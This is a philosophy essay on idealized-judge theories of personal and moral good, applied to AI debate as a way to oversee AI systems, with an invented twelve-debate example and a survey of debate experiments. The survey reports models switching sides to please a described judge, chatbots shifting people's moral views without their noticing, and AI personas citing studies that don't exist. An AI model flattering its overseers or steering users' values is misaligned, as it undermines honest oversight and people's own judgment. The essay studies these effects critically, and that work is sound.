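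A more modest alternative, which Sobel takes from Donald Hubin, counts only the things a person already wants for their own sake. If the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart would be disappointed by the marriage, that would be a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. This view gives many of the same answers without an idealized person. Enoch wants a rationale here too, since Hubin has to say why these desires count and others don't.

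In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that the problem remained. Sobel's argument does seem to answer the charge that only the desired results could motivate the idealization. Accuracy is a reason to improve a person's view of her options, and a theorist can apply it without knowing which option will win. How much it justifies beyond that is less clear. Ana could picture both lives accurately and still want the order on Sunday evenings and the law on Monday mornings. Each desire would be for its object as it really is, so accuracy wouldn't help her choose between them.

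### Reasons for an impartial judge

The reply also covers only personal good. Kauppinen says in *Fittingness and Idealization* that it justifies at best one part of the idealization there, and that it has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value. The second point seems right about Ana's income. She could have a perfectly accurate picture of what hunger is like and still care more about her holidays, so accuracy can't be the reason for preferring an impartial judge.

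Kauppinen offers a different rationale, which he traces to Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their first reactions get into trouble by their own standards. For example, they quarrel, buy garish wallpaper or fall ill. To avoid such trouble, they learn which reactions to discount and which to defer to. The ideal point of view for a given kind of problem is the one that most reliably helps people avoid this trouble. Kauppinen suggests that for conflicts between people with competing aims, this is the point of view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator, and for a person's own long-term interests, that of an ideal advisor. Neither suggestion assumes that there was already a right answer for the spectator or advisor to find.

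This explains why there should be several kinds of idealized judge, but it makes the choice of judge depend on what we count as the problem. If the problem is conflict, it is hard to explain why the hungry strangers in Ana's case matter, because they live far away and will never quarrel with her. Kauppinen could answer that a point of view that ignored distant people might avoid conflict in usual circumstances but not in unusual ones. That may be true, but Ana's reason to care about the strangers doesn't seem to depend on whether they might one day be able to complain.

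Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, also starts from Smith, but defends the appeal to ordinary practice that Enoch rejected. He imagines a child whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made. The child comes to find the praise unsatisfying because his mother has the facts wrong. Later he finds even her accurate praise unsatisfying because she has a personal stake in him, and he wants the opinion of somebody who doesn't. People who keep correcting for ignorance and partiality in this way end up imagining a spectator who is neither ignorant nor partial. Ben-Moshe argues that since approval settled whether conduct was proper to begin with, the corrected approval also settles it, rather than just providing evidence about it.

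A realist can reply that the child wanted to know whether the drawing was good. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that he hasn't refuted this. He argues that ordinary practice requires only that moral standards go beyond what any of us happens to approve of and that all of us could be wrong. An idealized spectator, he says, can meet both requirements.

### Which idealization?

Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealization in such theories can be. One fairly clear role is correcting a person's picture of her options. Another is turning a confused mixture of wants, principles and habits into one consistent set of values, and it is much harder to say what counts as doing that well.

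A thermostat has a setting that anyone can read, so we can give it better sensors and check that it is still set to 20 degrees. If Ana's values were like that, we could make her as knowledgeable as we liked and confirm that they hadn't changed, but we would hardly need to, because we could read them directly. Since they aren't, the theory has to say that her values are whatever the right process of improvement produces. The many candidates include learning everything, imagining everything vividly, reflecting until her principles and judgments fit together, and letting a parliament of her possible selves decide. Sobel cites Arthur Ripstein's argument that nobody can choose among such candidates without looking at their results, and that judging the results takes an independent standard. The blind tasting is a good counterexample for ice cream, where it is clear what the taster has to know.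 But more knowledge won't tell Ana how much weight to give her principles against her affections.

Persuading Ana is just as hard to distinguish from manipulating her. Suppose she reads an entirely accurate memoir by a nun that leaves most readers feeling that family ties are a kind of vanity. Before reading it, Ana would see this change as a corruption of her values, but afterwards she would say the book had helped her see what matters. If the worth of family ties didn't depend on her attitudes, we could ask which of her views was closer to the truth. But if it depends on what her attitudes would be once improved, we first have to decide whether reading the memoir is part of the improvement.

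One test is whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. If a hypnotist could just as easily have made her want to be a nun or a dentist, his influence shouldn't count. But people come to love their hometown by a process that would have worked with almost any other town, and we don't call that love a delusion. The memoir passes the test, since it could only have turned her against family ties, but it is still unclear whether to trust it.

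We could let Ana choose the process herself. But she may be as divided about methods as she is about the order, trusting long conversations on some days and solitary prayer on others. It is also unclear why her views about methods should overrule everything else she cares about. If her favourite method led to the conclusion that she should abandon her father, she might reasonably decide that something was wrong with the method. Treating her present choice of method as final would make it the one thing she couldn't be mistaken about, which is a bad feature in a theory whose appeal was that it allowed for mistakes.

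Letting the improved Ana choose the process would be circular, because we need a process to determine who the improved Ana is. We could instead require only that the Ana who emerges from a process endorse it. But many incompatible processes would pass this test, including some that everyone would now call brainwashing. A person who has just emerged from a cult's training programme, for example, will usually recommend it.

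Ben-Moshe, discussing work by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, finds the same dilemma in Smith's impartial spectator. If the spectator has to approve of his own reactions, the test is trivial, because he will. If a second spectator has to approve of them, we need to know why the second isn't the standard. Ben-Moshe lets the actual person decide, by asking whether she can recognise the best version of her moral self in the spectator. He thinks most people could, because the spectator is only a modest improvement on them. This avoids the triviality, but relying on the actual person's judgment has the drawbacks just described. They matter less when the idealization is modest, since Ana can check whether she recognises herself in someone who merely knows more and has no stake, but could hardly do so with a being who knew everything.

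Idealizing also has no natural stopping point. Suppose Ana's good is what five copies of her would agree on after a century of discussion. Fifty copies might catch a mistake of theirs in a thousand years, but the fifty could be wrong too. In practice anyone would settle for much less, which does no harm if the process is only a way of finding out what is good for Ana. It is a problem if the outcome of the process makes the answer true, because then the arbitrary number of copies or years is part of what makes her life go well. Ben-Moshe replies to a similar regress that past a certain point a higher standard would mean nothing to beings like us. That seems a sensible reason to stop, but it doesn't show exactly where.

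Perhaps the details don't matter because every reasonable process would reach the same conclusions, in which case most of these difficulties would disappear. Even if reasonable processes didn't fully agree, they might still agree on a good deal, such as that Ana should avoid thirty years of gambling and debt.

A more radical response is to stop treating any idealized self as the authority. Even if every process produced the same Ana+, Ana could refuse to follow her if she turned out to be cold and cruel. On this view, what Ana+ would want is information that Ana has to decide how to use, as she would with a wise friend's views. Deferring to Ana+ is Ana's own choice, and by making it she partly settles what kind of person she is. This fits how people use such thought experiments, and it removes the need to explain why an idealized self has authority over Ana. But it gives up on using the theory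 to determine what is good for her, and makes it harder to explain how she could choose badly, except by misunderstanding the facts.

### Debate rules as choices about the idealized person

Anyone who designs a debate makes the same choices in practice. The length of the debate determines how much the judge has to take in before her opinion counts. The speaking order determines which case is freshest in her mind, an effect researchers can measure. Choosing Ben as judge instead of Ana changes whose temperament responds to the arguments. A ban on emotional appeals implies that the right judge is unemotional, which fits Firth's observer, who has no particular passions, but not Sidgwick, who wanted the forecast to be emotional.

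If debate verdicts track facts that hold regardless of the debate, designers can defend a rule by showing that it produces true verdicts more often than the alternatives. Proponents of debate defend their rules this way. Their theorems compare a protocol with M(H), the output of a long plan carried out in full, and show that the honest side wins under certain conditions. The comparison is legitimate because M(H) doesn't depend on the debate. But if M(H) is also supposed to settle what is good for Ana, then the plan M is itself an idealization, and somebody has to defend it against other plans.

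Claims of reliability also need evidence. Researchers can measure whether debate makes judges more accurate on questions with known answers. Moral questions on which nearly everyone now agrees, such as whether it is wrong to own slaves, are a poor test because judges who already know the answer would get it right under almost any rules. The test would be informative only with judges who began with the wrong view, and to find them the designer must already know which views are wrong. That is possible for slavery but much harder for the questions people want to debate. If a protocol has a good record on the facts within a question, such as how many newcomers leave the order, that shows it handles those facts well, but it is weaker evidence that the protocol would correctly settle whether Ana should join.

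Suppose instead that verdicts constitute value, so that what is good for Ana is what she would conclude under ideal conditions. A debate could still be a more or less reliable guide to that conclusion, but we can't judge its reliability until we have specified which conditions are ideal. We therefore can't use reliability to choose those conditions. It would be circular to defend longer debates by saying that Ana's conclusions after longer debates are the true ones.

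Sobel's argument does better here. Letting Ana look up the order's regulations gives her a more accurate picture of what she is choosing, as does allowing a right of reply or holding the debate twice with the speaking order reversed. Like the designer of the blind tasting, someone who doesn't know whether Ana would be happier in the order can have a good reason to adopt these rules. So the justification for idealizing helps us choose some of the rules for a debate about personal good. It is less useful for choosing between two accurate descriptions of the same fact, and it doesn't determine how impartial a judge should be on a moral question.

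Kauppinen's rationale suggests asking what goes wrong without the rule. If Ana has often regretted decisions she made while tired, she has a reason to adopt a rule of sleeping on the verdict, and that reason doesn't depend on a prior fact about what is good for her. She can also decide to trust a certain kind of debate, since deferring is her own choice. But a developer who trains an AI system through debate makes this decision for millions of users. Lucia, the schoolteacher who heard only the system's answer, never chose the rules that shaped it. The designers' preferences about length, judges and permitted appeals would affect the advice she gets, much as a teacher's views affect what pupils learn.

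### Twelve debates about one question

One response to this difficulty is to hold the debate under a range of acceptable rules and count a verdict as settled only if it is the same under all of them. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's test, with debate rules in place of ways of presenting a choice.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether Ana would be better off in the religious order or in the law. They can have two replies each or ten, and either can speak last. They can use only checkable facts, facts and testimony from people who have lived both lives, or anything accurate, including vivid descriptions written to move her. These options make twelve protocols. Ana would remember the earlier debates when she judged the later ones, so suppose that a model trained on her past judgments predicts what she would decide after each debate on its own. The results might look like this.

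| What the debaters may use | Two replies, Alice last | Two replies, Bob last | Ten replies, Alice last | Ten replies, Bob last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | Law | Law | Law | Law |
| Facts and testimony | Order | Law | Order | Order |
| Anything accurate, including vivid description | Order | Order | Order | Order |

The order wins seven debates and the law wins five, so neither verdict is settled. Ana can still learn from the results that what the debaters may use matters far more than who speaks last. Who speaks last makes a difference in only one pair of debates, the short ones with testimony, and the effect disappears when the debaters have more time.

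The order's seven-to-five lead isn't a good reason to declare it the winner, because the count depends on how the rules are divided. Someone could split the rule about checkable facts into two, one allowing documents and the other allowing only spoken claims. If the law won under both, there would be sixteen protocols and the law would lead by nine to seven, although nothing about Ana had changed. Requiring unanimity avoids this, because adding a protocol that gives the same verdict as an existing one makes no difference. Adding one that disagrees can unsettle a verdict but can't reverse it.

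Removing protocols is more dangerous, because two critics can remove different ones and reach settled verdicts that contradict each other. An admirer of Sidgwick might strike out the first row on the grounds that checkable facts alone can't give Ana an emotional forecast. That leaves seven verdicts to one for the order. If she also strikes out the short debates because they leave too many replies unsaid, the four remaining protocols all favour the order. An admirer of Brandt might instead strike out the vivid descriptions on the grounds that they induce moods, and the testimony on the grounds that years of religious training can make people content with almost anything. The four protocols he has left all favour the law.

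Sobel's standard of accuracy supports dropping the short debates, whichever side that helps, because debaters can correct more mistakes in ten replies than in two. The same standard counts against relying on checkable facts alone, because Ana needs some idea of how the life feels. It would allow vivid descriptions that convey what the life is like and exclude those that only stir her up, although only someone who knew the life well could tell them apart. Applying the standard probably leaves a few long debates with testimony, and in this example those favour the order.

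But this depends on treating the testimony of contented nuns as accurate information about what the life would be like for Ana. An admirer of Brandt could accept that the nuns describe their contentment accurately and still object that the life has changed what they care about. Whether to discount contentment that a life produces in this way depends on what makes a life good, so anyone who decides which debate protocols are acceptable has to take a position on that.

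The choice of judge also matters. All twelve protocols used predictions about Ana. If we added the same twelve with Ben as the judge, and Ben would enjoy solitude more than Ana would, the full set might settle on the order for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Leaving Ben out is easy to justify because the question is about Ana's good, but that justification already relies on a claim about what personal good depends on.

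The rules about appeals affect the answer even more when the question is how much of her income Ana should give away. Suppose one set of rules admits only arguments about how much good the money would do, counting everyone equally. A second also admits appeals to special duties, such as Ana's to her father, and a third adds appeals to her own projects. Ana might have to give away nearly everything under the first set, but she might be allowed to keep enough to support her father under the second and a comfortable margin under the third. The three sets of rules amount to three moral theories. We would need a moral argument to rule any of them out, and if we keep them all, the question stays open.

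Some verdicts would hold across any sensible range of protocols. The result under all twelve would presumably be that Ana shouldn't enter the order tomorrow without telling her father, and perhaps that she should spend another month there before deciding. On the larger question, a system could show people like Lucia the whole table instead of a single answer. Lucia would see that her result depended mainly on whether to trust what contented nuns say about their lives, and she could ask someone who knows her how much weight to give that testimony.

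## What has happened when AI systems debated contested questions?

Ana's twelve debates are invented, but researchers have run many thousands of real debates between AI systems, few of them about moral questions. They usually test whether debate works by comparing the judge's verdict with an answer they already know, and there are no agreed answers to questions like Ana's.

Programming problems suit this method much better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used them along with visual logic puzzles so that a computer could check every verdict. A strong model proposed a solution, a second instance of it acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic, which researchers call consultancy. Adding the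 critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small number.

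Neither condition is easy to establish for Ana. We would need to know whether the order would be good for her before we could tell whether Bob is a better judge of that than she is. A judge can test an objection to a piece of code by working through an example, but Ana has no similar way to test the claim that she would come to love obedience.

Without an answer key, an experimenter can still measure how often a judge gives the same verdict when the debate is repeated, whether the verdict depends on who speaks first, how closely it follows what the judge or the debaters thought beforehand, and how many judges change their minds. These measurements all bear on whether a judge resembles her fully informed self, although they don't measure accuracy.

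### Four debaters, one judge and 145 questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, started from 300 questions with no answer key. Fifty were contentious matters of opinion, and the rest were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project once she realizes that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question several times and then answered a reworded version. The researchers treated a model's consistent answer as its prior belief. They dropped every question that any of the four models answered inconsistently, which left 145.

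Dropping those questions made the prior beliefs easier to identify, but it also removed the cases most like Ana's choice about the order. The models had settled answers to the remaining 145 questions, though people may disagree about them.

The four models then debated each other in every pairing, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's latest argument while writing its own. Each debater argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each of these debates twice, with the arguments in swapped positions, which produced 24 verdicts per question. In sequential debates, the second speaker could answer the first within the same round, and these produced 12 verdicts per question. There were also eight consultancies per question, each with a single adviser.

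The judge usually favored the same side each time a question was argued. The more popular side received on average 85.9% of the verdicts on a question in sequential debates and 84.5% in simultaneous ones, against 77.7% in consultancies, which have a single adviser. This share can't fall below 50%, and a judge who tossed a coin would average about 61% over 12 verdicts, 58% over 24 and 64% over eight. So the judge was more consistent than chance would explain, and the difference between debate and consultancy is larger than it first looks.

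If Ana favoured the order after nearly every debate we could hold, regardless of who argued or how they worded their arguments, that would be good evidence that her informed self has a definite wish. But we would see the same thing if she had made up her mind before anyone spoke. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of their result. The lower figure for consultancy fits this explanation, because a lone adviser pulls the judge towards whichever side it is defending, whereas two opposed debaters may roughly cancel out and leave the judge's view unchanged.

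The experimenters measured the four debaters' prior beliefs but not the judge's, so either explanation could account for the 85%. Asking the judge for its view before the debate would help to distinguish them. If the verdicts nearly always matched that view, the debates would have added little. If they regularly moved to the other side and stayed there, the arguments would be the more likely cause.

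All four models won more often when they argued for their own prior stance. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a model defending a position it doesn't hold is in one sense lying. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably learned from much the same text as the debaters and may simply have agreed with them. The winning arguments weren't obviously better. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it usually found those against the model's own stance clearer, more relevant and better supported. GPT-5 may be a poor judge of arguments, but if it is a good one, something other than the quality of the arguments swayed Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shouldn't happen to an idealized person.

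The debater's skill also mattered. In simultaneous debates, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though each model argued both sides. Such imbalances are why Irving and colleagues wanted the two debaters to be about equally strong.

### Picking a side to suit the judge

Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, one model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to clash with the model's own stance. For example, a model that put doing one's duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the described judge would like, but they rarely switched without a description. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they expected no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected one.

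The actual judge never played these characters, because it was instructed to remain objective. We therefore know that the models tried to please the judge, but not whether they would have succeeded.

If the debaters know about Ana's yearly retreats, they may both guess that she would like to hear the case for the order. The experiment's rules forced the second model to take the opposite side, but in the original proposal for AI debate, each debater offers its own answer. Two debaters that make the same guess about Ana might both propose the order, and then she would never hear the case for the law.

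Carro and colleagues used no human judges, and newer models have replaced the five they used, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. The eagerness to please probably deserves more attention than the win rates, because any system that learns by winning has an incentive to develop it.

### The same question in a different order

The second speaker had a large advantage in the sequential debates. Each pairing of models produced 290 debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if speaking order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, it won far more than chance could plausibly explain. The second speaker can reply to everything its opponent says, while its opponent has no chance to answer its final statement.

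Part of the second speaker's advantage may come from the side it defended rather than from speaking second. The first speaker chose its side, often abandoning its own stance to suit the described judge, and the second speaker took the other side. If the actual judge shared the models' usual stance, the second speaker would often have defended the position the judge already preferred. Alternating which model opens doesn't remove this problem when both models abandon the same stance.

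Speaking last is a disadvantage in some other arrangements. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams of two weaker models and one stronger model on 798 multiple-choice questions, using ten combinations of models. The three models spoke in turn for four rounds and decided by majority vote, without a separate judge. When the stronger model spoke last, it had much less influence on the final answer, and the team got fewer questions right. Telling it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved the team's accuracy.

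The two results are compatible. In a team that votes, every later speaker has read the first answer and may build on it. A separate judge reads the whole exchange before deciding, and no one replies to the last argument. A designer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first or the last position is always stronger.

Xu and colleagues could call the effect an error because their questions had right answers. On a moral question, we can say only that the same judge, with the same question and debaters, reached a different verdict when the speaking order changed. This is path dependence, and it has been measured. If the verdict constituted Ana's good, what was good for her would depend on whether Alice or Bob spoke last.

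Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found a similar dependence when models debated everyday dilemmas. They collected 3,272 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models, with no separate judge, discussed each case until they agreed on who was to blame, for up to four rounds.

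How readily GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts depended on whether the models answered at the same time or in turn. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of cases. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became one of the most conforming, and its verdicts depended heavily on what others had already said.

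One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 stuck to a verdict once it had given one, but followed others' verdicts if it was shown them first. If people behave the same way, it will be harder to separate insight from prior belief. Asking Ana for her opinion before the debate tells the experimenter where she started, but it may also make her less willing to change her mind. An experimenter could check for this by asking only half of the judges beforehand and comparing the final verdicts of the two halves.

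An AI panel can also reach the same verdict after some of its members are replaced. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes two AI panels on how hospitals should allocate scarce ventilators in a pandemic. Each panel had six personas, such as an intensive-care nurse and a disability-rights advocate. They made opening statements, replied to one another and then voted by secret ballot on four policies. The second panel had a Kantian and a legal specialist in place of a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. Both panels voted four to two for ranking patients by prognosis and using a weighted lottery to break ties.

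Of the four personas that sat on both panels, however, three changed their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist had wanted to move ventilators to patients with better prospects, but switched to the lottery after the legal specialist raised the risk of lawsuits. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery to a rule against withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to help another. A test that counts a verdict as settled when every acceptable set of rules produces it would miss these changes. These were only two runs, and the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. Still, someone asked to accept the verdict might reasonably care whether it depended on fairness to patients or on fear of being sued.

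### Judges who already have a view

Factual questions allow a cleaner test of how prior beliefs affect judges, because experimenters can see whether judges move towards the truth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

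The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after, and the results for people in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over a single adviser was much larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points against 4.7 for the other judges. But debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points. The difference comes from the single adviser, who made mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer gave it up about 60% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Overall, they went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with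 a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent seems to have protected judges from being talked out of right answers, which is a good part of what removing errors was supposed to achieve.

It is less clear that debate overcame a mistaken outlook. The sceptics started nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their scepticism can't have misled them much about these claims.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They chose topics for which a false general belief makes the false specific answer more tempting. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Across five experiments they recruited 507 people, each of whom judged only once. The debaters were instances of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by more than twice as much as in the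 COVID-19 study.

In one version, judges heard a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. A person who had absorbed the facts would also revise her related beliefs, so the debates may have corrected judges' answers on single claims more than their wider views, which would be a modest improvement by the standards of Railton's A+.

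Confident judgments were more accurate, however. Three-quarters of the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. Letting several judges vote, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy.

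Carro and colleagues found that debate can reinforce an AI judge's prior beliefs. They instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the correct general belief about a topic and others to hold the mistaken one. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% in the first group and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% in the second. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering the first group's accuracy to 75% and raising the second's from 11% to 21%. Some other models did better. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the mistaken belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

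This looks like the amplification of bias that Irving and Askell feared, but the judges' instructions may be a less worrying explanation. The judges were told to answer from their assigned point of view, and also to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its view may have been obeying the first instruction rather than weighing the evidence badly.

The variety of a panel of AI judges mattered more than its size. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers during discussion 16.5% of the time and mistaken ones 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8% of the time. When all the judges have the same blind spot, more discussion seems to spread the resulting mistakes.

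The behaviour of AI judges matters because developers will probably use models to predict human verdicts. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time and the real people 70.1%. But the simulated judges were poor predictors of particular people. In debates they gave the same answer as the person they imitated 66.1% of the time, when two unrelated judges with those accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time. A simulated person might therefore be well informed without closely resembling the real one.

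### Do changed moral views last?

An informed change of mind should outlast the conversation that caused it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the same people discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before judging it again. The chatbot always reasoned from moral rules with some participants and always from consequences with the others. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

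The two groups began with indistinguishable views. After the conversations, the first group gave more weight to rules and the second to consequences, but neither gave up its other commitments. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on attachment to rules and nearly 1.0 on concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalized the arguments and were not just being agreeable.

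That is probably right, but chance determined which arguments each person internalized. If the assignment had gone the other way, many of them would presumably have leaned the opposite way and held on to that view just as firmly. Lasting conviction is therefore weak evidence that a person has reached the view she would hold if fully informed.

A chatbot can move the same person's moral judgments in either direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The chatbot then argued for a more lenient judgment if the rating was high and a harsher one if it was low. On a nine-point scale, low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. About two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8,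 so the change had not faded. Ratings didn't move after neutral conversations, and Teng and colleagues say further analyses showed that the effect wasn't just extreme ratings drifting towards the middle on their own.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because people found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. This inference is shaky, since people can like a salesman while knowing that he is trying to persuade them. A better test would tell participants afterwards what the chatbot's instructions had been, show them the best case for the other side, and ask whether they still stood by their new ratings. Teng and colleagues didn't ask this, though it is what a defender of the idealized verdict would most want to know.

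Some people change their moral judgments much more easily than others when an AI argues against them. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, then showed them ChatGPT's case against whatever they had answered. Afterward, 32% changed their answer when the sacrifice meant pulling a switch, and 37% did when it meant pushing a man off a footbridge. People with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to change it, while general trust in AI made no difference. Older participants with lower scores on cognitive tests were especially likely to change their minds about the footbridge.

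Low confidence is a reasonable ground for changing one's mind, and Ana might be right to give way on a question this close. But trouble keeping a complicated argument in mind is not a reasonable ground, because idealization is supposed to remove that kind of limitation.

In all three experiments, each person heard only one side. The COVID-19 study gives some reason to expect that an opponent would reduce the changes in people's views, because its judges changed their answers less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. But nobody seems to have tested whether changes in moral views after a two-sided AI debate last for weeks, or whether people later endorse them.

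Another way to judge a change of mind without knowing the right answer is to compare it with how ordinary people's opinions change when they become better informed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls to make this comparison. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts, and pollsters record opinions before and after. The result is about as close as anyone has come to observing what a public would think if it knew more.

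Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom spent about ten minutes discussing one of twelve policy topics with one of six chatbots. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. A control group that talked to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern. But the chatbots barely changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the deliberative polls had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

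The most likely reason for the difference is that participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, and chatbot users don't. An AI debate would expose users to disagreement, but not from other people. Agreement between averages is also weak evidence about any one participant, and Ana's question is about an individual. Average opinion could shift just as it does in a deliberative poll while many people moved away from the views they would have held after attending one.
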